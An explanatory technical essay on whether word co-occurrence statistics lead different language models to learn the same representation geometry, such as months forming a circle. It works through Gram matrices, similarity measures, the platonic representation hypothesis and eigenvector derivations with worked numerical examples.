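# Do training statistics make different models learn the same representation geometry?

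## The claim and the background it needs

Language models turn words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and models from different makers tend to arrange the vectors for related words in the same shapes. In the standard example, a model's vectors for the months, seen in a suitable two-dimensional view, lie on a loop in calendar order, with December next to January. Vectors for historical years lie along a rippled curve, and a linear formula recovers a city's latitude and longitude from its vector.

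One explanation puts the cause in the training text. The argument has three steps:

1. The statistics of text fix a shape. How often two months appear near each other, relative to how common each word is, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. March and April behave like September and October. A table of frequencies with that regularity yields a circle.
2. Models learn those statistics in the course of learning to predict text, and their vectors take on the shape.
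3. Models trained on similar text therefore share the shape, whoever built them.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They derived the loop mathematically for word embedding models, small models such as word2vec that learn only from which words occur near each other. They found that the predicted curve, embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model all agree closely. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the reasoning from the calendar to other symmetries. For example, transposing or inverting major and minor chords leaves their statistics unchanged, and the circle of fifths then emerges in the learned chord vectors.

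The three steps are not equally well supported. Anyone with a corpus can check the first by counting. The second is a theorem for word embedding models but only an observation for large language models, which also learn from word order and long contexts. The third holds only if the relevant statistics match across different companies' training texts and nothing else in training overrides them. It also depends on what "share the shape" means, because the phrase has several easily confused meanings.

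### Vectors, Gram matrices and spectra

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding table holds one vector, a row of numbers, for each token, and that vector is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through the model's layers, each of which transforms them. The vector at a given token after a given layer is a hidden state, and it depends on the surrounding text. The word "bank" therefore has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but different hidden states. Both embeddings and hidden states count as representations of the input.

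The individual numbers in a representation usually mean little, because the axes are arbitrary. Models can instead be compared by their representation geometry, which is the distances and angles among a set of vectors. The Gram matrix records this geometry. Its entry for two words is the inner product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). Three such entries give the squared distance between vectors *x* and *y*, which is *x·x + y·y − 2x·y*.

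Consider three invented models that represent four months with two numbers each.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 0) |
| April | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| July | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−3, 0) |
| October | (0, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

Models A and B have no row in common. Yet the inner product of January and April is 0 in A, and in B it is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6, which is also 0. Working through the other pairs gives both models the same Gram matrix:

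| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| July | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Model B is model A rotated by about 53 degrees. Model C is model A with the first axis stretched threefold, which changes the Gram matrix. In model C, January's inner product with itself is 9.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so researchers use principal component analysis to view them in fewer dimensions. The method subtracts the average vector from every vector, then finds the direction along which the results vary most, called the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The circle of months usually appears in a plot of the top two or so components.

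A Fourier spectrum describes how a coordinate changes along an ordered set of words, such as the months. Any sequence of twelve monthly values is a sum of waves that complete zero to six whole cycles in a year, and the spectrum gives the strength of each wave. If the months form a perfect circle, one coordinate follows a cosine of calendar position and another follows a sine, so only the one-cycle wave is present. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, weaker, faster waves appear in further components and produce the ripples.

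The last tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as a city's latitude, from the vectors. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the property, but it does not determine much of the geometry. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) make this point about brain recordings in *Representational geometry*, where a classifier can separate two categories of stimulus under many different arrangements of the points. For example, a probe that distinguishes January from July does equally well on models A and C.

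### Grades of sameness

Two models can have "the same representation" in at least five senses.

- Same type of shape: both put the months on a closed loop, though one loop may be round and the other long and thin.
- Same order of distances: if June is closer to July than to October in one model, it is closer in the other as well, whatever the actual distances.
- Same distances up to rotation: a rotation or reflection, which mathematicians call an orthogonal transformation, carries one set of vectors onto the other. Most researchers also allow one overall change of scale.
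- Same map up to any linear transformation: a single matrix, free to stretch and shear, carries one set onto the other.
- Same individual features: single neurons, or single directions, respond to the same property of the input in both models.

Models that match up to rotation also match in shape, in the order of distances and up to a linear transformation, but models can match in one of these three weaker ways and not in another. Model C is an exact linear transformation of model A, and both are loops, yet April and October are among the farthest pairs in A and are the closest pair in C. Conversely, three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 have their distances in the same order as points at 0, 1 and 10, but no linear map takes one set to the other.

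*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty similarity measures and sorts them by the transformations they ignore. Reordering the neurons or applying a rotation preserves all distances and angles. Uniform scaling preserves angles but multiplies every distance by the same factor. A general invertible linear map preserves neither. Any similarity measure therefore depends on a judgment about which differences matter, and two measures can give different results for the same pair of models without either being wrong.

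One reason to ignore all linear differences between representations is that if one network's layer is a stretched version of another's, the next layer can undo the stretch with its own weights and leave the output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives two arguments against ignoring them. First, training by gradient descent is sensitive to such stretching, and networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, so the relative scale of directions carries information that a linear-invariant measure discards. Second, the paper proves that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score.

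The theorem matters for the months because there are only twelve of them, while a hidden state has thousands of coordinates. A matrix can map any twelve linearly independent vectors exactly onto any other twelve, so a perfect linear fit between two models' month vectors is no evidence that the models share a geometry. A linear map is informative only when a researcher fits it on some words and tests it on others.

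Sameness up to rotation does not have this weakness, and image models provide early evidence for it. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports that orthogonal transformations aligned convolutional networks well when the networks had the same architecture and training data. But even when two models match exactly up to rotation, their individual features may differ. Models A and B have identical geometries, but the first coordinate of model A separates January from July and does not separate April from October, while neither coordinate of model B does this.

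The most direct way to compare geometries is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare brain regions, species and computer models. Researchers give both systems the same inputs, compute the similarity or distance between every pair of representations within each system, and correlate the two tables. If the inputs are the twelve months, each table has 66 values, one for each pair. Kriegeskorte and Kievit stress that this method doesn't require working out which neuron in one system corresponds to which neuron in the other.

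With ordinary straight-line distances, RSA between models A and B is exactly 1. Between A and C it is about 0.32 with the usual Pearson correlation and 0 with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. So a single pair of models, related by an exact linear map, can score anywhere from "the same" to "unrelated" depending on the grade of sameness the measure tests. The choice of distance also matters. A distance popular in neuroscience is one minus the correlation across neurons, which subtracts each vector's average over its coordinates, and a rotation can change that average. Centred kernel alignment and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the most common measures in work on whole models, also start from relations among inputs within each model.

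### From convergent learning to the platonic hypothesis

The question is older than large language models. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same data, varying only the random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. The researchers then paired each neuron in one network with the most strongly correlated neuron in another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in every network and others had no counterpart. Groups of neurons often covered the same low-dimensional subspace in different networks even though the individual neurons differed, which suggests the networks shared the same geometry, or something close to it, without sharing all their features.

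In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the stronger claim about features. They proposed studying networks through circuits, which are small groups of features and the weights that connect them. One of the essay's three founding claims was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found neurons that detect curves in four different image architectures, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They also warned that correlation between neurons can mislead, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will often fire together. If universality held in its strongest form, interpretability researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. They would have to study a few important models one at a time if it mostly failed.

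Later evidence on whether different models share circuits is mixed. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that, for pairs of large vision models, a few hundred shared features are enough to recover 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, which studies how language models compare numbers, finds consistent circuits within the Qwen family but qualitatively different ones in other families.

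Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, framed the debate around two scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful models end up with roughly the same representations. They tested these scenarios with stitching, which joins the lower layers of one trained image network to the upper layers of another through a simple trainable layer. Stitching networks of the same architecture that differed only in their random start added up to 3% error. When one network was trained on labelled images and the other without labels, stitching added up to 5%.

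Those small penalties favour the Anna Karenina scenario, though it is unclear how much they show about geometry. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small networks could be stitched with high accuracy even when the layer supplied came from much later in one network than the layer it replaced in the other. They suspect that the connecting layer produces a representation that works in the receiving network but differs from the one that network normally uses at that point.

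The platonic representation hypothesis (PRH) adds a claim about what the models converge to. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) state that networks trained with different objectives, on different datasets and kinds of data, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces." The name refers to Plato's cave, where images and text are the shadows and the world casts them. Under this hypothesis, the representations of an image model and a text model should become more alike, given enough scale and variety of data.

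The PRH is a much broader claim than the one about months. The mathematics overlaps, because the idealised learners that Huh and colleagues analyse also end up with inner products that match co-occurrence statistics. But the PRH is about the co-occurrence of events in the world, while the argument about months depends only on the co-occurrence of words in a corpus.

### Same world, same text, same architecture

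If two models agree, at least three things could be responsible.

Different models might learn the same geometry because their training data describes the same world. Snow, school terms and harvests follow the seasons, so any adequate record of human life will contain a yearly cycle. The models might also match because they were trained on the same text. "May" is also a common verb and a woman's name, and if two models both placed May slightly off the circle of months for that reason, the match would reflect English usage rather than the calendar. Finally, the models might match because they have similar layers, optimisers and ways of splitting text into tokens that favour some arrangements over others whatever the data.

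Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains why some kinds of agreement between models are stronger evidence of convergence than others. More capable models trained on the same data may agree more simply because they are better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is stronger evidence, and agreement between text models and image models is stronger still. Even then, the choice of test data can exaggerate the agreement. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who advised three of the four people who proposed the PRH, objects that its main comparison used Wikipedia pictures with their captions, which contain much the same information by design.

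Taken literally, the word-statistics explanation attributes the shared geometry to shared text, because its equations contain only word counts. It is compatible with an explanation based on the shared world, since the counts may be regular because the time of year influences what people write, and Karkada and colleagues build a model of that kind. It competes more directly with an explanation based on shared architecture. Huh and colleagues concede that some convergence may come from the habits of the people who design AI systems and from the hardware that makes certain designs practical.

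The early experiments cannot separate these causes. The four networks of Li and colleagues had the same architecture and were trained on the same images, as were the networks in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*. Released language models have much the same problem, because most are transformers trained on large, overlapping collections of web text about one world. Separating the causes requires training models with the same architecture on different text, or models with different architectures on the same text.

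## How word statistics fix a shape

The word-statistics explanation begins with a table of co-occurrence counts. Karkada and colleagues used the English Wikipedia of November 2023, about 2.7 billion words after cleaning, and kept only the 25,000 most frequent words. For every pair, they counted how often one word falls within sixteen words of the other, giving closer pairs more weight. From these counts they calculated P(i, j), the share of all co-occurrences that involve words i and j, and P(i), the overall share of word i.

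From these they built a normalised co-occurrence matrix, M⋆, with one row and one column for each word:

M⋆(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] ÷ ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The product P(i)P(j) is the rate at which two words would co-occur if they were independent. An entry of M⋆ is positive when the words appear together more often than chance and negative when they appear together less often. Two words that co-occur at twice the chance rate get 0.667. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio of their actual co-occurrence rate to the chance rate, is 0.693. The two measures are close when co-occurrence is near chance, but the gap grows as it moves further away. For a pair that never co-occurs, M⋆ is −2 while the PMI is minus infinity. This difference matters because the next step is a least-squares fit, and embeddings fitted that way to raw PMI perform poorly.

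### From the table to the vectors

Word2vec moves the vectors of words that occur near each other closer together and pushes other pairs apart. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed that, with no limit on the number of dimensions, PMI is the solution to word2vec's training problem. In 2025, Karkada and co-authors showed that running word2vec is approximately the same as solving the simpler problem of choosing word vectors to minimize the squared difference between each pair's inner product and its M⋆ entry, summed over all pairs.

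This simpler problem has an exact solution in terms of eigenvectors. An eigenvector of M⋆ is a pattern of numbers, one for each word, that comes out of multiplication by M⋆ unchanged except for a constant factor, the eigenvalue. The whole matrix is a sum of such patterns, and a large eigenvalue marks a pattern that accounts for much of the table. If the embedding has d dimensions, the best fit keeps the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. In symbols,

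W = Φ√Λ

Here row i of W is the vector for word i, the columns of Φ are the eigenvectors scaled to length one, and Λ contains the eigenvalues. The square root appears because an inner product multiplies two vectors, and √λ × √λ = λ. If d is large enough and no eigenvalue is negative, the fit is perfect and the Gram matrix of the embeddings equals M⋆. The block of M⋆ where the month rows and columns cross then gives the geometry of the months.

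Karkada and colleagues obtained their Wikipedia embeddings by computing the eigenvectors of M⋆ and applying the formula, without running word2vec. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* does the same. The predicted and "learned" curves in these papers match closely, but comparing them only tests whether real counts are as regular as the theory assumes. The claim that word2vec's training reaches the solution rests on the 2025 result.

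### Why a regular table produces waves

The central assumption, translation symmetry, is that for words on a scale such as the calendar, P(i, j) equals P(i)P(j) times a function of only the distance between the two words. Each entry in the months' block of M⋆ is then a function K(Δ) of the number of months Δ between the pair, counted the shorter way round the year. The block is therefore a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

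The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves, and a short calculation shows why. Number the months t = 0 to 11 and take a wave with k cycles a year, cos(2πkt/12). Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for month t, the sum of K(a) cos(2πk(t + a)/12) over all offsets a. The rule for the cosine of a sum splits this into two parts:

- cos(2πkt/12) times the sum of K(a) cos(2πka/12);
- minus sin(2πkt/12) times the sum of K(a) sin(2πka/12).

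The sum in the second part is zero, because the months a places before and a places after have the same K and opposite sines. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λₖ = the sum over a of K(a) cos(2πka/12)

So the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave with k cycles is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue λₖ, and together the two waves place month t on a circle at an angle of 30k × t degrees. Twelve months give five such pairs and two single waves. One single wave is constant and disappears when the average vector is subtracted. The other alternates in sign from month to month. For n evenly spaced words, the circle with k cycles has radius √(2λₖ/n).

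### Twelve months worked through

Suppose the table for the months follows the rule

K(Δ) = cos(2πΔ/12) + 0.25 cos(4πΔ/12)

The formula for λₖ gives 6 for the one-cycle wave and 1.5 for the two-cycle wave. Each value occurs twice, for the cosine and the sine, and the other eight eigenvalues are zero. The radii are √(2 × 6/12) = 1 and √(2 × 1.5/12) = 0.5. Each month therefore has four coordinates. Two place it on a large circle, which the months go around once, and two place it on a small circle, which they go around twice. January and July are opposite each other on the large circle and share a point on the small one. Adjacent months have an inner product of cos 30° + 0.25 cos 60° = 0.991, which matches the rule.

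A model with only two dimensions keeps the large circle and loses the small one, so its adjacent months have an inner product of 0.866. A third model has all four dimensions but multiplies each eigenvector by λ instead of √λ. It keeps both circles, but the ratio of their radii is 4:1 instead of 2:1. The table gives the inner products for all three models, with the third rescaled so that its large circle also has radius 1.

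| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions, √Λ | 1.25 | 0.991 | 0.375 | −0.25 | −0.625 | −0.741 | −0.75 |
| Two dimensions, √Λ | 1 | 0.866 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.866 | −1 |
| Four dimensions, Λ | 1.063 | 0.897 | 0.469 | −0.063 | −0.531 | −0.835 | −0.938 |

All three models put the months on a loop in calendar order. The inner product falls at every step along every row, so the distances have the same order in all three models, and RSA with rank correlation gives a perfect score of 1. But no combination of rotation and uniform scaling maps any one model's representation onto another's. In the first model, July is only slightly farther from January than June is (2.00 against 1.995), while in the second the difference is larger (2.00 against 1.93).

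Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole Gram matrices, is 0.97 between the first and second models and 0.98 between the first and third. The large circle dominates the calculation, so two models can score close to 1 even if one lacks half of the other's dimensions.

### Which waves come out strongest

Translation symmetry guarantees waves but not a visible circle. If every pair of different months co-occurred equally often, the table would still be circulant, but all the waves would have the same eigenvalue and the months would be equally far apart in the representation. A circle stands out only if co-occurrence declines smoothly as months get further apart in the yearly cycle, so that K is large for near neighbours. A slow wave has nearly the same value at neighbouring months, so their contributions add up to a large eigenvalue. A fast wave changes sign within a few months,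 so the contributions cancel.

Karkada and colleagues found that real counts for both months and years decline roughly exponentially with distance. For a cyclic sequence with many evenly spaced words, the radius of the circle with n cycles is then proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence declines, on a scale where the full cycle has length 2. The radius always shrinks as n grows, which is why the top two principal components show a plain loop. But it shrinks slowly. Whatever the value of σ, the two-cycle circle has more than half the radius of the one-cycle circle, so the ripples are a substantial part of the shape.

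For a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* reports eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the one-cycle pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the two-cycle pair. Exact symmetry would make the two eigenvalues in each pair equal. Because they differ, the main loop is about 17% longer in one direction than in the other. The second loop is about two-thirds the size of the first.

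The exponential curve fits well except on the diagonal of the table, which records how often a month appears near another mention of itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that a constant error there adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so the waves and their order stay the same, but the proportions of the shape change. Adding 1.5 to each diagonal entry of the worked example raises the eigenvalues from 6 and 1.5 to 7.5 and 3, which lowers the ratio of the radii from 2:1 to about 1.6:1.

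Historical years don't wrap around, so their table is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues could still solve the problem exactly for excess co-occurrence that declines exponentially with the gap between years. The coordinates are again sines and cosines, but they complete a fractional number of cycles because the sequence has ends. Ordered by eigenvalue, sines and cosines alternate instead of forming pairs with equal eigenvalues. For example, if the excess co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half the sequence, the first coordinate completes about 0.65 of a cycle and the second about 1.05. The first changes almost steadily from the earliest year to the latest while the second rises and then falls, so together they trace an open horseshoe. Further coordinates add the ripples. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has small kinks at the two world wars because so many articles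 discuss those years that their statistics differ from those of other years.

The same waves explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a weighted sum of the coordinates approximates a word's position on its scale. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the error for evenly spaced words on a cyclic scale. In one dimension, with many words, the top 21 components leave at most about 6% of the squared error. For a two-dimensional map, the bound falls more slowly, with the square root of the number of components. The result holds only if the slow waves have the larger eigenvalues. Real places are unevenly spaced, so the team computed the predicted patterns for US states numerically.

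### Symmetries beyond the calendar

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the argument from calendar shifts to any group of relabellings that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. The relabellings in a group are reversible, and applying any two in succession gives another in the group. The embedding coordinates are then entries of the group's irreducible representations, the basic matrices that multiply in the same way as the relabellings combine. For calendar shifts, these entries are the ordinary waves.

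For the 24 major and minor chords, which are symmetric under transposition and inversion, the theory predicts two interleaved circles of equal radius, one for the major chords and one for the minor. The angle between the circles depends on the music. In 371 Bach chorales, a table that obeys the symmetry exactly accounts for 82% of the variation in the real table, with 19 free numbers instead of 300. The strongest wave completes five cycles over the twelve semitones, so chords one semitone apart are 150 degrees apart on the circle. Chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart are only 30 degrees apart, which produces the circle of fifths. The symmetry determines which waves are possible, but the slowest need not be the strongest, because their strength depends on the counts.

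The theory also covers points on a sphere. If the co-occurrence of stars and constellations depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the coordinates are spherical harmonics, which are like waves on a sphere. They come in blocks of three, five, seven and so on, and the block of three reproduces the sphere itself. Co-occurrences in four stargazing guides, with 131,000 words in total, gave a rough version of the sphere. The average cosine similarity between predicted and measured positions was 0.55, against 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. But another corpus about the same world can imply a different geometry. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky (a correlation of 0.01), because most uses of those words had nothing to do with astronomy.

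### What the statistics leave undetermined

The derivation shows which differences can remain between two models with the same M⋆. Some are differences that no comparison of distances and angles can detect. One of these is an overall rotation, which leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. Like word2vec, the two-layer linear networks in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) have this freedom, because the solution for their hidden weights contains an arbitrary orthogonal matrix.

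The phase within a sine-cosine pair is also arbitrary. The two waves share an eigenvalue, so any rotation within their plane fits equally well, and January can sit at any angle on the circle. Such a rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged but can alter a plot. The third principal component of the months may be any phase of the two-cycle wave, so the saddle shape in three-dimensional plots can be turned differently relative to the loop. In practice, irregularities in the counts make the eigenvalues in each pair slightly different, which favours particular axes, and models trained on the same text could share those axes.

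Other differences do change the geometry. The relative radii of the circles depend on how the learner weights each pattern, as in the 2:1 and 4:1 models. Word2vec also keeps two vectors for every word, one for the word as a target and one for the word as context for others. The training objective depends only on inner products between the two sets, so stretching or shearing one set with any invertible matrix leaves the objective unchanged if the other set undergoes the compensating change. Minimizing the objective therefore fixes the word vectors only up to an arbitrary invertible linear transformation.

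Karkada and colleagues recover the √Λ weighting by assuming that the context vectors start as a rotated copy of the word vectors. In the idealised limit of very small steps, gradient descent then keeps the two sets in balance throughout training. The starting point and the training method are therefore partly why two such models share actual distances and not just a linear map.

The last difference is the cut-off, since a model with d dimensions keeps only the d strongest patterns. Stopping training early can have the same effect. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) shows that gradient training from small initial weights can learn the patterns one at a time, the largest first, so a model that stops early resembles one with fewer dimensions. The effect depends on the loss function. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports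 that, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, a reweighted squared error makes the network learn all the patterns at the same time.

Two models trained on text with the same word statistics should therefore have the same waves in their representations. The distances between words will match only if the models also keep the same number of waves and weight them the same way.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

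The exact results need at least as many embedding dimensions as the rank of M⋆, which is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. Real models have far fewer, since a matrix for 25,000 words can have up to 25,000 non-zero eigenvalues and embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A model with too few dimensions keeps the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary rather than those that best describe the months, so the calendar pattern has to be among the strongest for the months to form a circle. Karkada and colleagues find that the circle still appears at 1,000 dimensions, which they attribute to the many other words that vary with the seasons.

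The simplest version of the theory also assumes that M⋆ is positive semi-definite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. This is convenient because the Gram matrix of a set of real vectors never has any. But the assumption is false for real text, and in the Wikipedia table about as many eigenvalues are negative as positive. Negative eigenvalues can lead two learners to different month geometries from the same statistics. Suppose the coefficient 0.25 in the worked example were −0.25, which would make the second eigenvalue −1.5. A learner with one vector per word would have to drop the small circle, while a balanced learner with separate word and context vectors would keep it at radius 0.5, because the context vectors can carry the minus sign.

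When a model learns two sets of vectors, the Gram matrix of the word vectors equals M⋆ with the sign of every negative eigenvalue flipped. Karkada and colleagues show that their predictions still hold if the positive and negative parts of M⋆ each have translation symmetry. But computing those parts requires counts for the whole vocabulary, so they fitted their curves to the months' block of M⋆ instead. As a result, their predictions usually miss the overall size of the shape, although they appear to get the waves' frequencies and relative sizes right.

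Translation symmetry is only approximate. In the 17-million-word sample, a table that depends only on the number of months between two words accounts for 87% of the variation in the real month counts. "May" causes much of the deviation. It appears about 19,000 times, roughly six times as often as the other months, and mostly as a verb. Keeping only the uses of "May" next to a number or another month, about 16% of the total, raised the average cosine similarity between predicted and measured month positions from 0.90 to 0.96.

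Finally, the theory assumes a learner driven only by pairwise co-occurrence, which is true of word2vec but not of a transformer.

### From word embeddings to next-word prediction

The proofs of Karkada and colleagues, and their extension to other groups, cover word embeddings but not transformers. The closest result for the training objective of large language models is in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026). Du, He and Su remove everything below the final layer and optimise two sets of vectors directly, one for contexts and one for possible next words. A word's score in a context is the inner product of the two corresponding vectors. They choose both sets to minimise the usual next-word prediction loss, with a fixed limit on the total squared length of the vectors in each set.

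Here the symmetry is in the correct predictions instead of the co-occurrence counts. After "A project starts on Monday and finishes on", the next word might be Tuesday in 50% of cases, Wednesday in 30% and Thursday in 20%. If the project starts on Tuesday, the same percentages apply one day later. Du and colleagues prove that with such targets, every optimal solution has a circulant table of scores and circulant Gram matrices for both the context vectors and the word vectors, which again leads to sine and cosine pairs.

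The proof takes any table of scores, shifts it by each possible number of days, and averages the results. The average is circulant, needs no larger a budget than the original, and has no higher a loss because the loss function is convex. An asymmetric table therefore cannot do better than the best circulant one. A further step shows that it cannot tie either, given the theorem's assumption that the best solutions use the whole budget. The theorem also requires at least as many dimensions as candidate words.

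In this model, the relative radii are set by a separate optimisation rather than by the word-embedding theory. That optimisation depends on the targets and the length budgets, which represent training settings such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The theorem also does not guarantee that the slow waves come first. Du and colleagues prove that when the candidate words are fully interchangeable, as colour names might be across many people's answers about their favourite colour, the word vectors are all at equal angles to one another and do not form a circle.

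The model also leaves out most of a transformer's structure. Each context vector can be placed wherever the loss is lowest, whereas a real network has to compute all its context vectors with one shared set of weights. The model includes only a handful of words and a matching set of symmetric prompts, isolated from the rest of the vocabulary. The theorem identifies the arrangement that minimises the next-word loss under these conditions, but it does not guarantee that training a full network will reach it.

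## Why different learners might reach the same representation

The derivations for word embeddings and next-word prediction each cover one kind of learner trained on one kind of data. The PRH concerns learners that differ in both, such as an image model trained on photographs and a language model trained on text. Huh and colleagues support it with an idealised argument in which such learners end up with the same Gram matrix, and they give three reasons why real models might get closer to this result as they grow.

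### The argument from co-occurring events

Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of discrete events. Each event produces an observation, such as a picture or a phrase. They assume that observations match events one to one, so an event always produces the same picture and no two events share a picture.

The learner in their argument is contrastive. It receives pairs of observations and has to distinguish positive pairs, which occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, which were drawn independently at random. Its only tool is the inner product of the two observations' vectors, and the best possible score for a pair is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. If a share q of the training pairs are positive, then a and b turn up as a positive pair with probability qP(a, b) and as a negative pair with probability (1 − q)P(a)P(b). The best score is therefore

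log odds = log [P(a, b) ÷ P(a)P(b)] + log [q ÷ (1 − q)]

The first term is the PMI of a and b, and the second is the same for every pair. For example, if two events co-occur at twice the chance rate and a quarter of the training pairs are positive, the odds are 2 × 1/3. Their logarithm is 0.69 − 1.10 = −0.41, where 0.69 is the PMI.

InfoNCE, a widely used objective, gives the same result. The learner must pick the true partner of a from a list that also contains random decoys. The best score is PMI plus a term that could depend on a. Since the score is an inner product, it is symmetric in a and b, as is PMI, so the extra term must be a constant.

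Under the one-to-one assumption, pictures of two events co-occur exactly as often as the events themselves, and so do their descriptions. The PMI tables for events, pictures and descriptions are therefore identical, and an ideal image learner and an ideal text learner have the same inner products up to a constant. The constant cancels in the squared distance, x·x + y·y − 2x·y, so every distance is the same for both learners.

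This requires vectors whose inner products match the table, and such vectors exist only if the table has no negative eigenvalues once the constant is added. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists when different events never co-occur more often than chance and each event co-occurs with itself often enough. For real word counts, some negative eigenvalues probably remain whatever the constant. The closely related table M⋆ for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and adding a constant to every entry can remove at most one negative eigenvalue.

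### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the argument on colour. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixel colours within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and computed the PMI of each pair of colours. They then looked for positions in three dimensions that placed colours with high PMI close together.

For text, they took 20 English colour words and put each into three short sentences, such as "This color is" followed by the word. They took vectors from two versions of the language model RoBERTa, one trained only to fill in missing words and the other trained further with a contrastive objective. They placed these vectors in three dimensions too, then rotated, shifted, scaled and flipped every layout to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that colours the same distance apart look equally different to people. The image layout and both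 text layouts roughly matched the human layout in CIELAB.

Earlier work fitted a linear regression from word vectors to colours. The team avoided this because it distorts distances and easily overfits with 20 points, so their match is more informative than a successful linear probe. But only the image layout comes directly from a PMI table, since the text layouts come from trained language models. Colour may also be an unusually easy case, because three dimensions describe it almost completely, while most of what images and text share is far more complicated.

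### Three pressures toward convergence

The PMI argument describes an endpoint for ideal learners. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect real models to move toward a common endpoint:

- **Many tasks.** Every extra task rules out representations that cannot support it, so fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. Predicting the next word across the internet amounts to a very large number of tasks.
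- **Large capacity.** If there is a best representation, two small models may both be unable to express it and settle on different approximations. Two large models are more likely to reach it, even if their architectures differ.
- **Simplicity bias.** A large model can fit the same data in many ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits. Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency gets stronger with size.

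These pressures could plausibly make models more alike, but the first two, more tasks and larger models, can't determine which geometry the models learn. The next layer can undo any stretch of a representation, so every stretched version performs equally well on every task. Training on more tasks rules none of them out, and a larger model can express them all. Any preference among them has to come from simplicity bias or some other feature of training.

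### What a model's outputs determine

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) calculates how much of a representation the outputs determine. It covers models that assign a vector f(x) to each context and a vector g(y) to each possible output, with the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form.

The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, y and y′, is f(x)·[g(y) − g(y′)]. If two models give identical probabilities, this number is the same in both. Suppose the vectors have M dimensions. Choose M pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model, and make those differences the columns of a matrix, L for one model and L′ for the other. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every context, and inverting Lᵀ gives

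f(x) = A f′(x)

with the same invertible matrix A for all contexts. The proof needs at least M + 1 possible outputs, which is easy for a language model: GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

Two models with identical predictions have the same final-layer representation up to a linear map, so months that form a round loop in one model can form a long, thin loop in the other. This theorem does not cover earlier layers.

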